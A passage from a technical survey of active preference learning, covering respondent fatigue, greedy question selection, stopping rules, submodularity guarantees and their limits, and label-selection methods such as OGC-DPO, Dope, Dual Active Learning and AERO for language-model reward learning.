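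Fatigue is therefore not inevitable over a dozen or so questions. Reward learning sessions can be far longer, though. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh asked participants 150 questions per task. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Exhaustive or Exhausting Evidence on Respondent Fatigue in Long Surveys*, randomised the order of questions in household interviews that lasted two to three hours. An additional hour made people 10 to 64% more likely to skip a question. The interviews asked factual questions, such as how much people spent, rather than comparisons, but the results suggest that long sessions tire respondents.

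There is much less evidence from people who teach robots. *Asking Easy Questions* randomly mixed the questions from its two selection rules in its user study, so any fatigue affected both rules equally. That makes the comparison fair, but the study does not show how much worse the last answers were than the first.

### Fatigue that looks like a preference

In the 1994 survey, fatigue hardly affected the estimated preferences. An hour of travel time was worth 11.60 guilders without a correction for fatigue and 11.24 with the coarser of two corrections. Bradley and Daly attribute this to the random order of the questions, which made fatigue affect every feature about equally.

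Greedy selection does not ask questions in random order. Suppose a passenger cares equally about speed and about the gap to the car in front, and the two options in every question differ in utility by 2. The software asks about speed while the passenger is fresh, and about the gap once their sensitivity has dropped to 37% of its starting level. The passenger picks the speed they prefer 88% of the time and the gap they prefer 68% of the time. Software that assumes constant sensitivity will estimate that the gap matters 37% as much as speed. Collecting more answers in the same order will increase its confidence in this wrong estimate.

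Greedy selection also tends to order questions badly. As the posterior narrows, the most informative questions compare options that are closer in value, so the closest choices come last, when fatigue harms the answers most.

### People who change their minds

Repeated questions can also change the way people decide. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) tracked people's mouse and eye movements as they chose between products or between sums of money received at different dates. In one of the four studies, 300 people each answered two sets of 16 questions about money. Respondents increasingly relied on shortcuts that suited the task, such as comparing the options on one attribute and partly neglecting others. In both kinds of task, the measured preferences predicted other behaviour best after as few as seven questions.

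More consistent answers are therefore not always better. A person who has settled on a shortcut may answer very consistently. This could explain some of the rising sensitivity that Hess and colleagues found, though they think it more likely that respondents were learning what they wanted.

Preferences can also shift between sessions. Keswani and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues in which people decided who should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants' feature weights varied significantly from one day to the next. The researchers also repeated six comparisons in every session, and on some of these, people departed from their most common answer 10 to 18% of the time.

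Greedy selection can easily miss such a change because it stops asking about whatever seems settled. In the merging example, five answers of "30 mph" in a row make the fast driver about 22,000 times as likely as the slow one. Asking again would then gain only 0.0001 bits, so the software asks about other topics. If the passenger later comes to prefer 20 mph, the software may never detect it. Even if it does ask again, it needs five contrary answers to return to even odds. Random selection would at least return to the subject from time to time.

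Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 of 50 comparisons. Before the change, active selection always predicted choices better than random questions. With five features, it generally regained its lead after the change. When people switched after ten comparisons to using only their most important feature, selection by information gain overtook random questions again within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a later change, active selection often did no better than random questions for the remaining comparisons, and sometimes did worse. It did worst when people switched to an entirely new set of weights.

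### The 2019 stopping rule

One response to fatigue is to treat each question as a cost. *Asking Easy Questions* gives every question Q a cost c(Q), measured on the same scale as information, which might reflect the time it takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The robot picks the question with the highest net value

information gain − c(Q)

and stops when even the highest net value is negative. A theorem in the paper states that stopping is optimal if and only if this happens.

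Half of the theorem is sound, since asking a question with a positive net value and then stopping is better on average than stopping now. The other half, that no series of questions can have a positive net value if no single question does, has a flawed proof. Like the paper's guarantee for information gain, the proof doesn't account for the fact that a surprising answer can make the next question more informative.

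The earlier robot is 90% sure that the person prefers A to B. Asking once gains 0.19 bits on average, but a surprising "B", which comes 20% of the time, raises the expected gain from asking again to 0.47 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.20 bits, the robot stops under the rule without asking. Suppose instead that it asks once, and asks again only after a "B". The first question loses about 0.01 bits on average and the option of a second adds about 0.05, for a net gain of about 0.04 bits. The rule can therefore make the robot stop too early, though the loss here is small.

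The rule uses only the person's present state, so it may stop the questions for good when a tired person could usefully answer more after a night's rest. It should also weigh the value of each answer against the damage that tiring the person does to later answers. For the long videos in the illustration, this damage is 3.4 bits, several times the value of the answer. To calculate it, the designer has to predict the rest of the session, which is the planning that greedy selection is meant to avoid.

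The paper's tests do not address these difficulties, because the simulated people never tired. The cost was lower for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others. The researchers set the one free constant in the cost using 100 simulated people, then tested the rule on 100 new ones. In all four tasks, the robot stopped asking questions with a total net value close to the best possible.

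### Order, breaks and other annotators

Asking easier questions is an obvious remedy, and information gain already favours them. But a question with a clear answer can still be tiring, for example when it compares two long videos that take a minute to watch.

A system that picks ten questions at once can also choose their order. If tiredness depends only on position and the questions concern separate weights, the system can find the best order from a table of what each question would be worth in each position. This is a standard assignment problem, which a computer can solve without checking all 3.6 million orders. The designer still has to know how quickly this particular person tires, and the evidence above suggests that some people get better before they get worse, or do not tire at all.

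Breaks may restore a person's attention, but they also give preferences time to change. Participants in the kidney study had a day between sessions, and many came back with different weights. A system that pools answers across sessions should repeat some earlier questions to check whether preferences have changed.

When several people can answer, the system can send each question to whoever is least tired. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender*, ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests on five datasets, including handwritten digits and breast-cancer records, this led to fewer labelling errors than ranking without mood and fatigue, though the accuracy of the trained models improved less. The annotators were simulated, with fatigue set to lower their performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in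 others, so the tests show that the method can exploit such an effect if it exists. The approach suits labels with a correct answer better than preferences, because asking a fresher annotator does not reveal what a tired passenger likes.

### Guarantees for sequences

Some researchers have extended adaptive submodularity to problems where order matters. Mitrovic, Kazemi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sequence Submodularity*, represent order by a graph with an arrow from one item to another if choosing them in that order adds value. In their example, a viewer gets more from the second *Lord of the Rings* film after seeing the first. Each item also has an arrow to itself for the value it has in any position. Their greedy method picks the most valuable available arrow at each step and adds whichever of its items are still missing. It achieves at least the following share of the best plan's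 value:

γ / (2d + γ)

Here d is the largest number of arrows that point to any one item. The number γ is 1 if the value of the arrows is adaptive submodular and less than 1 if gains can rise as answers come in.

If order doesn't matter, each item has only its own arrow, so d = 1 and the guarantee is at most 33%. If every question in a pool of 100 affects every other, d = 100 and the guarantee falls to 0.5%. Mitrovic and colleagues show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share for every such graph, so a better proof could not remove the problem entirely.

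Fatigue also fits this framework badly. The theorem requires that no arrow has a negative expected value, so the framework can represent a good order adding value but not a tiring question reducing the value of later ones. *Adaptive Cascade Submodular Maximization* (2020) comes closer, because it allows an added item to lower the value of the existing sequence. It guarantees 12% of the best plan's value for functions that meet its own versions of monotonicity and submodularity. A designer would first have to prove that learning from a tiring person meets those conditions. If it does and the best plan would gain 5 bits, the guaranteed gain is 0.6 bits.

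## 2023 to 2026: guarantees used in language-model preference learning

Language-model developers can avoid two problems that arise in robotics. They can divide the questions among many annotators, so nobody has to answer hundreds in a row. They also usually generate a finite pool of prompts in advance, with two or more answers to each, so a program can score every pair instead of searching a continuum of trajectories for the best question. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested Dual Active Learning on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language-model answers.

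Reward models are now neural networks with billions of parameters, which makes exact Bayesian updates even less feasible than in robotics. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the network is frozen except for its last layer, a weighted sum of features that the network computes for a prompt and an answer. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Other difficulties are that annotators differ in reliability and that comparisons are usually labeled in batches, because choosing them one at a time is slow. In a simulation with only five weights, a run of Dual Active Learning took 1,001 seconds when it chose one comparison at a time and 28 seconds in batches of 50.

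### The information in one comparison

Robotics methods often measure information in bits, while many language-model methods use *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probability of an answer depends on small changes in the weights.

Let z be the features of answer A minus the features of answer B, so that the utility difference is w·z. Let p be the Boltzmann probability that the annotator picks A, and let y be 1 if they pick A and 0 if they pick B. The log-probability of their choice is

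y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p)·z, so the derivative of the log-probability simplifies to

(y − p)·z

This is zero on average, and the Fisher information is its average square. Since y equals 1 with probability p, the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), which gives

Fisher information = p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ is the *outer product*, a table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. With a single weight, it is z².

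| Utility difference | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, but a choice between two identical trajectories carries no information because their feature difference z is zero. A passenger with w = 0 is indifferent between merging at 20 and 30 mph, and also between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 in both cases. The Fisher information is 1 for the first pair, where z is 2, and 0.0004 for the second, where z is 0.04. The most informative comparisons are between options that differ greatly in their features but that the annotator values about equally.

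Fisher information depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so programs use their current estimate instead. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

### A guarantee for frozen weights

The information from independent answers adds up. Let

M = λI + Σ p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

where the sum runs over the questions asked and λI stands for a weak prior. The plausible weights then fill an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of M grows. Choosing questions to maximise the determinant, or its logarithm, is called *D-optimal design*. One more question raises the logarithm by

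log(1 + p(1 − p)·zᵀM⁻¹z)

The quantity zᵀM⁻¹z is the remaining variance of the utility difference between the two answers. Every question adds to M, so this variance can only fall. If p stays fixed, the gain from a question can only fall too, so the log-determinant is submodular. It also never decreases as questions are added, so by the 1978 theorem a greedily built batch achieves at least 63% of the best batch's gain.

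For example, with λ = 1, an estimate of w = 0 and two features, a question whose options differ by 2 in one feature has a gain of log 2, or 0.69. Asking it again gains 0.41, while a question whose options differ by 2 in the other feature still gains 0.69.

The argument requires the program to freeze its estimate of the weights. Suppose the estimated utility difference for a question is 4, so that p(1 − p) is 0.018. If answers to other questions move that difference to 0, p(1 − p) rises to 0.25, which can make the question up to 14 times as informative. The guarantee therefore covers the choice of one batch between two updates. Within that batch, the objective does not depend on the answers, so an adaptive plan has no advantage over a fixed list.

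As with bits, a batch that scores 63% of the best possible value on this logarithmic scale can be much worse than the best batch. If the best batch divides the variance in every direction by 100, a greedy batch may divide it by only 18.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use this argument for a method called OGC-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. A question in OGC-DPO consists of a pair of answers and one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so an annotator may judge a pair for harmlessness alone. The gain of a question is

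log(1 + (q − p)²·φᵀV⁻¹φ)

Here q is the language model's current implied probability of choosing A, and p is a small predictor's estimate of the annotator's probability of choosing A for that objective. The vector φ is the direction in which the label would push the model's parameters, and V records the directions that earlier labels for the same objective have covered.

OGC-DPO replaces the factor p(1 − p) with (q − p)². When q and p are both 1/2, Fisher information is at its highest, but OGC-DPO gives the question a score of zero because the label is not expected to move the model in either direction. The method favours pairs on which objectives conflict. If annotators probably prefer A for helpfulness (p = 0.8) and B for harmlessness (p = 0.2), no value of q matches both, and q differs from at least one of them by 0.3 or more. Excluding such pairs lowered average reward in all nine combinations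 of model and dataset tested.

Vu and colleagues prove the 63% bound for each round, with the features fixed. They state that the bound applies to how well the selected questions cover the directions of change and does not guarantee anything about the resulting policy.

### Choosing proportions instead of questions

A designer who chooses proportions instead of individual questions does not need greedy selection. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for prompts with K answers each, which an annotator ranks from best to worst. Its method, Dope, computes the share of questions that each prompt should receive. Maximising the log-determinant over shares is a convex problem, so a program can find the exact optimum. The paper extends Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem to show that these shares also minimise the largest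 prediction variance across prompts.

The method computes these shares before anyone answers a question, so it has no estimate of w. It therefore replaces the terms that depend on w with a constant lower bound, which weakens the error bounds by a constant factor.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with d features and n rankings of K items each, the largest squared prediction error across prompts is, with high probability, at most of order K⁶d²/n. They assume that the features and weights are bounded and that people rank items according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Boltzmann model to rankings. The bound gets worse as K grows, even though longer rankings contain more information, and the researchers note that the dependence on K may not be tight.

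They also bound the expected number of pairs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order. Each pair contributes at most

exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d)

where Δ is the utility difference and C is an unspecified constant. This is below 1 only if n exceeds C·K⁴d²/Δ². One of their experiments had K = 5 and d = 100. For a utility difference of 0.1, n would have to exceed 625 million times C, and the experiment used at most 500 rankings. The bound correctly predicts that errors eventually fall exponentially, but it has no bearing on budgets of that size. They also prove no matching lower bound, so it remains unknown whether Dope is near-optimal.

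### Choosing the annotator too

Dual Active Learning applies the determinant rule to annotators as well as comparisons. If an annotator has rationality β, the information in their answer becomes

β²·p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

with p now computed from β times the utility difference. At each step the method picks the comparison and annotator that most increase the determinant of the summed information, collects the answer and re-estimates the weights.

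Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. The factor β²·p(1 − p) shows why:

| Utility difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

When one answer is clearly better, a very consistent annotator almost always picks it, so their choices show which answer is better but little about how much better. A less consistent annotator picks the worse answer more often, and how often they do so shows the size of the difference.

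The researchers therefore suggest that developers should not send legal questions only to lawyers. The theorem only weakly supports this advice, because it assumes that all annotators share the same reward and differ only in consistency. If the system only has to choose between two equally likely candidate rewards with opposite preferences of strength 2, the more consistent annotator (β = 2) provides 0.87 bits and the less consistent one (β = 1) provides 0.47.

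According to the main theorem, as the number of labels grows, the estimation error approaches a normal distribution whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant that any design can achieve. The familiar loss of 37% disappears in this limit because each question becomes a tiny part of the total, so greedy selection resembles walking uphill in small steps on a surface with a single peak.

The theorem requires a correct reward model with fixed features, known values of β and enough variety in the pool to identify every weight. It also assumes that the system can repeat a comparison and get a fresh answer each time, but a recorded dataset usually has one fixed label per comparison.

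A further theorem bounds the loss of a policy that uses the learned reward. The policy is *pessimistic*, meaning that it maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data. Its loss is at most

2·√((C₁/T)·(d·log(e + C₂T/d) + log(2/δ))) × coverage

with probability 1 − δ after T labels. The coverage term is large if the questions revealed little about the features of the best answers. The loss therefore falls roughly as 1/√T. The PRISM experiment had 3,072 weights and 5,000 labels. With both unknown constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.9 times the coverage term. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that probably says very little about the policy.

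### Regret and label counts

In 2023, Mehta and colleagues were among the first to formalise active learning for language-model preferences. They measured success by the *suboptimality gap*, which is the reward of the best available answer minus that of the answer the learned policy picks, taken at the prompt where this difference is largest. Das and colleagues used the same measure for active preference optimisation (APO), which selects the comparison whose utility difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the bounds in this line of work as typically of order d/√T.

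According to *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), Das and colleagues also proved that drawing prompts uniformly at random leaves a constant gap under practical label budgets. An example from Mukherjee and colleagues makes this plausible. In it, only one prompt in the pool provides information about one of the three features. If the pool has 10,000 prompts, 1,000 random questions miss that prompt about 90% of the time, and the learned reward then contains nothing about the feature. The example shows that random selection can fail badly, but not that real pools concentrate information about a feature in so few prompts.

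Bounds of order d/√T are the same for easy and hard problems. Zhao and Jun instead count the labels needed to get the preferred answer right for every pair in a particular pool, with probability 1 − δ. Let H be the average information per label when the system divides its labels among the comparisons in given proportions. After n labels, the variance of a utility difference is about zᵀH⁻¹z/n. The sign of the difference becomes clear once its square is several times this variance, so the difficulty of the pool is

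ρ* = min over proportions of max over comparisons of (zᵀH⁻¹z)/(w·z)²

The algorithm works in rounds, dropping comparisons whose preferred answer is already clear and concentrating labels on the rest. The leading term in its label count is ρ* times logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs. Ignoring logarithms and absolute constants, the leading term and the lower bound differ by a factor of at most 1.2 if no utility difference exceeds 2, and at most 7 if the limit is 4. These results assume Boltzmann answers, a correct linear reward model and no exact ties.

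The bound has other terms besides the leading one, and the algorithm begins with a warm-up whose length the theorem prescribes. For the researchers' synthetic test, with 15 weights and 100 comparisons, the formula requires more than six million labels at δ = 0.05. They used 75 in a practical version of the algorithm. The theoretical version must also repeat all its main-round questions at the end, because its confidence bound is not valid for questions that depended on earlier answers.

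For practical use, Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule. It picks the comparison with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval − |estimated utility difference|

where the width is measured from the centre. A positive value means that the interval still includes zero. APO might ask about a difference of 5 ± 3, but this rule would prefer 0.5 ± 1, since the sign of the larger difference is already known.

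The analysis of the rule covers one family of problems. Each of d comparisons concerns a separate weight, and every utility difference is 1 except one, which is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rule needs d + 1/ε² labels, while selecting by width alone needs d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 200 and 10,000 labels.

The advantage depends on the goal of ranking every pair correctly. With ε = 0.01, the greedy rule uses 99% of its labels on the near-tie, although a policy that gets that pair wrong loses only 0.01 units of reward. A developer who mainly wants good answers could reasonably stop collecting labels much earlier.

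### Risk removed and risk remaining

Most guarantees for greedy selection concern how much uncertainty it removes, measured for example by volume or entropy, but users care about how much remains. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (Mussmann, 2026) studies this difference in *linear regression*, where each answer is a number equal to a weighted sum plus normally distributed noise. This case is unusually favourable for greedy selection because the model is correct and adaptive planning offers no advantage. The remaining uncertainty depends only on the questions asked, not on the answers.

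The risk is the expected squared error of the weights. For a set S of questions it equals

f(S) = trace[(Λ + Σ vvᵀ)⁻¹]

where v is a question's feature vector divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Λ is the inverse of the prior covariance. (The paper's text equates Λ with the covariance itself, but its formula for the posterior requires the inverse.) The trace adds up the variances of the individual weights.

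Suppose the risk starts at 1 and the best plan lowers it to 0.01. A greedy plan that lowers it to 0.5 achieves 51% of the best plan's reduction but leaves 50 times as much risk.

Mussmann proves the first bound on the remaining risk itself. It depends on the *maximum initial leverage score*

h = max vᵀΛ⁻¹v

which is the largest ratio, over all available questions, of the prior variance of the quantity measured to the variance of the noise. The bound is

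greedy risk / best risk ≤ h + 1.582

The proof works with 1/f instead of f. Lowering the risk raises its reciprocal, so greedy selection makes the same choices. For a single weight, 1/f is the precision of the estimate, and the precisions of separate measurements simply add up. With several weights, questions can help each other, but only to a limited extent. Mussmann uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show that

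joint gain of a set of questions ≤ (1 + h) × sum of their separate gains

The usual greedy argument then applies with a weaker constant. One of the best plan's k questions closes at least 1/(k(1 + h)) of the remaining gap in 1/f, so after k greedy steps at most a fraction e^(−1/(1+h)) of the gap is left. Taking reciprocals gives the bound.

Mussmann constructs problems in which greedy selection leaves (1 + h)/5 times the best plan's risk, so no better proof could remove the dependence on h. The maximum leverage in these problems is the larger of h and 4. In the smallest problem, the system can ask four questions about four weights, whose prior variances are 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47. Four of the available questions each measure one weight and divide its variance by 5. Another four each measure a different mixture of all the weights, with much less relative noise.

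For h = 100, asking about the most uncertain weight lowers the total variance by 0.80. A mixed question lowers it by only 0.71, because one equation cannot determine four unknowns. Greedy selection therefore chooses a single-weight question at every step, even though four mixed questions would have determined all the weights accurately.

| Plan | Total variance left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
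| No questions | 2.86 | – |
| Four single-weight questions (greedy) | 0.57 | 80% |
| Four mixed questions | 0.028 | 99% |

Greedy selection removes 81% as much variance as the mixed questions do, well above 63%, but it leaves 20 times as much variance remaining. For h = 1,000, it leaves 200 times as much.

A vague prior makes h large, because h is proportional to the prior variance. If the noise and the prior for the measured quantity both have a standard deviation of 1, then h = 1 and greedy selection leaves at most 2.6 times the best plan's risk. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead, h = 100 and the limit is 102 times. Designers often choose a vague prior because it seems cautious, but here it allows greedy selection to perform much worse. With so much initial uncertainty, almost any question greatly reduces risk, so the size of that first reduction is a poor guide to which questions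 work well together.

A system can reduce h by first asking questions that cover every direction. The bound then applies to the remaining questions, with the posterior as the new prior, but it compares greedy selection only with other ways of choosing those remaining questions.

The theorem does not cover comparisons, because the information they provide depends on the estimated weights. If the weights were held fixed, an answer would provide as much information as a numerical measurement with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. With a prior standard deviation of 2 for the most uncertain utility difference, h would be at most 1. With a standard deviation of 20, h could reach 100.

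### Chosen labels against random ones

Active selection saves many labels when simulated people behave as the method assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated rankings from a model fitted to Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences. Dope needed 300 labels to match the best result that random selection, APO and other methods achieved with 1,000.

The results are much less consistent when the labels do not come from the assumed model. Vu and colleagues compared random selection with three active methods, giving each 1,800 labels. Reward models supplied the labels and also scored the trained language models. The table shows the average scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

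| Language model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

Random selection beat both older active methods with all three models. On two other datasets, with four and five objectives, the four methods scored nearly the same. OGC-DPO led random selection by 0.09 to 0.65 points, with scores of roughly 68 to 80. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, ActiveDPO had a higher average than random selection only once. OGC-DPO had the highest average every time, but the reported spread covers three evaluation seeds, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

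Dual Active Learning tests reward models using scores from people. Each model was trained on 5,000 labels and then picked one of two to four answers to each PRISM prompt. The researchers averaged the scores people gave the answers each model picked.

| Selection rule | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators (Dual Active Learning) | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
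| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Dual Active Learning beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Choosing only the comparisons, and not the annotators, did worse than random selection, even though it used the same determinant rule. The full method also needs preference data in advance to estimate how consistent each group of annotators is.

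Zhao and Jun report a more favourable result for selecting comparisons. They trained a reward layer on Anthropic's dataset in batches of 50 labels and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Selecting comparisons with their greedy rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences throughout than random selection or four other active rules. D-optimal design did well at first but improved little later, while asking about the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the greedy rule beat all five alternatives at every budget, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

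A plausible reason for the failures is that uncertainty-based selection favours unusual comparisons, which random selection would rarely pick. If the frozen features cannot represent what people want, favouring these comparisons changes which wrong reward the system learns, as it did with misspecified models in robotics. In the test with Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, ActiveDPO and APO made the model more harmless but less helpful, whereas OGC-DPO improved both.

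### Letting an ensemble decide

Selecting questions by ensemble disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, does not use the information matrix. If the ensemble's reward models were exact draws from a normal posterior, the variance of their predicted utility differences would estimate zᵀM⁻¹z, which also appears in the log-determinant gain. But networks trained from different starting points only roughly approximate such draws, so the 63% bound does not apply.

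*AERO* uses disagreement within the ensemble to decide which prompts need outside labels. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the best one. The system computes the entropy of the votes and splits each batch into high- and low-disagreement prompts at the point that best separates the two groups. High-disagreement prompts go to an *oracle*, the trusted source of labels, and the ensemble labels the rest.

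Singhal and colleagues motivate this with query by committee, an older method with strong guarantees in its own theoretical setting. They support their version with experiments that used a reward model as the oracle. For the same number of oracle labels, AERO had higher win rates than three other methods with both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of them, online DPO, does not actively choose its questions. AERO also trains the language model on labels from its ensemble, so better selection may explain only part of its lead.

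Votes can split for unimportant reasons, such as two answers being almost equally good. AERO therefore discards a pair if the ensemble members' individual predictions are, on average, close to even. For a single prediction, the cutoff excludes probabilities between 0.29 and 0.71. Zhao and Jun's rule targets these near-ties because their goal is to rank every pair correctly.

The ensemble's members can also all agree on a wrong label. When they do, AERO sends the prompt to the ensemble instead of the oracle, and the language model trains on that label. AERO keeps these labels out of the ensemble's own training data so that the mistake does not reinforce itself there, but AERO cannot detect the mistake from disagreement alone.
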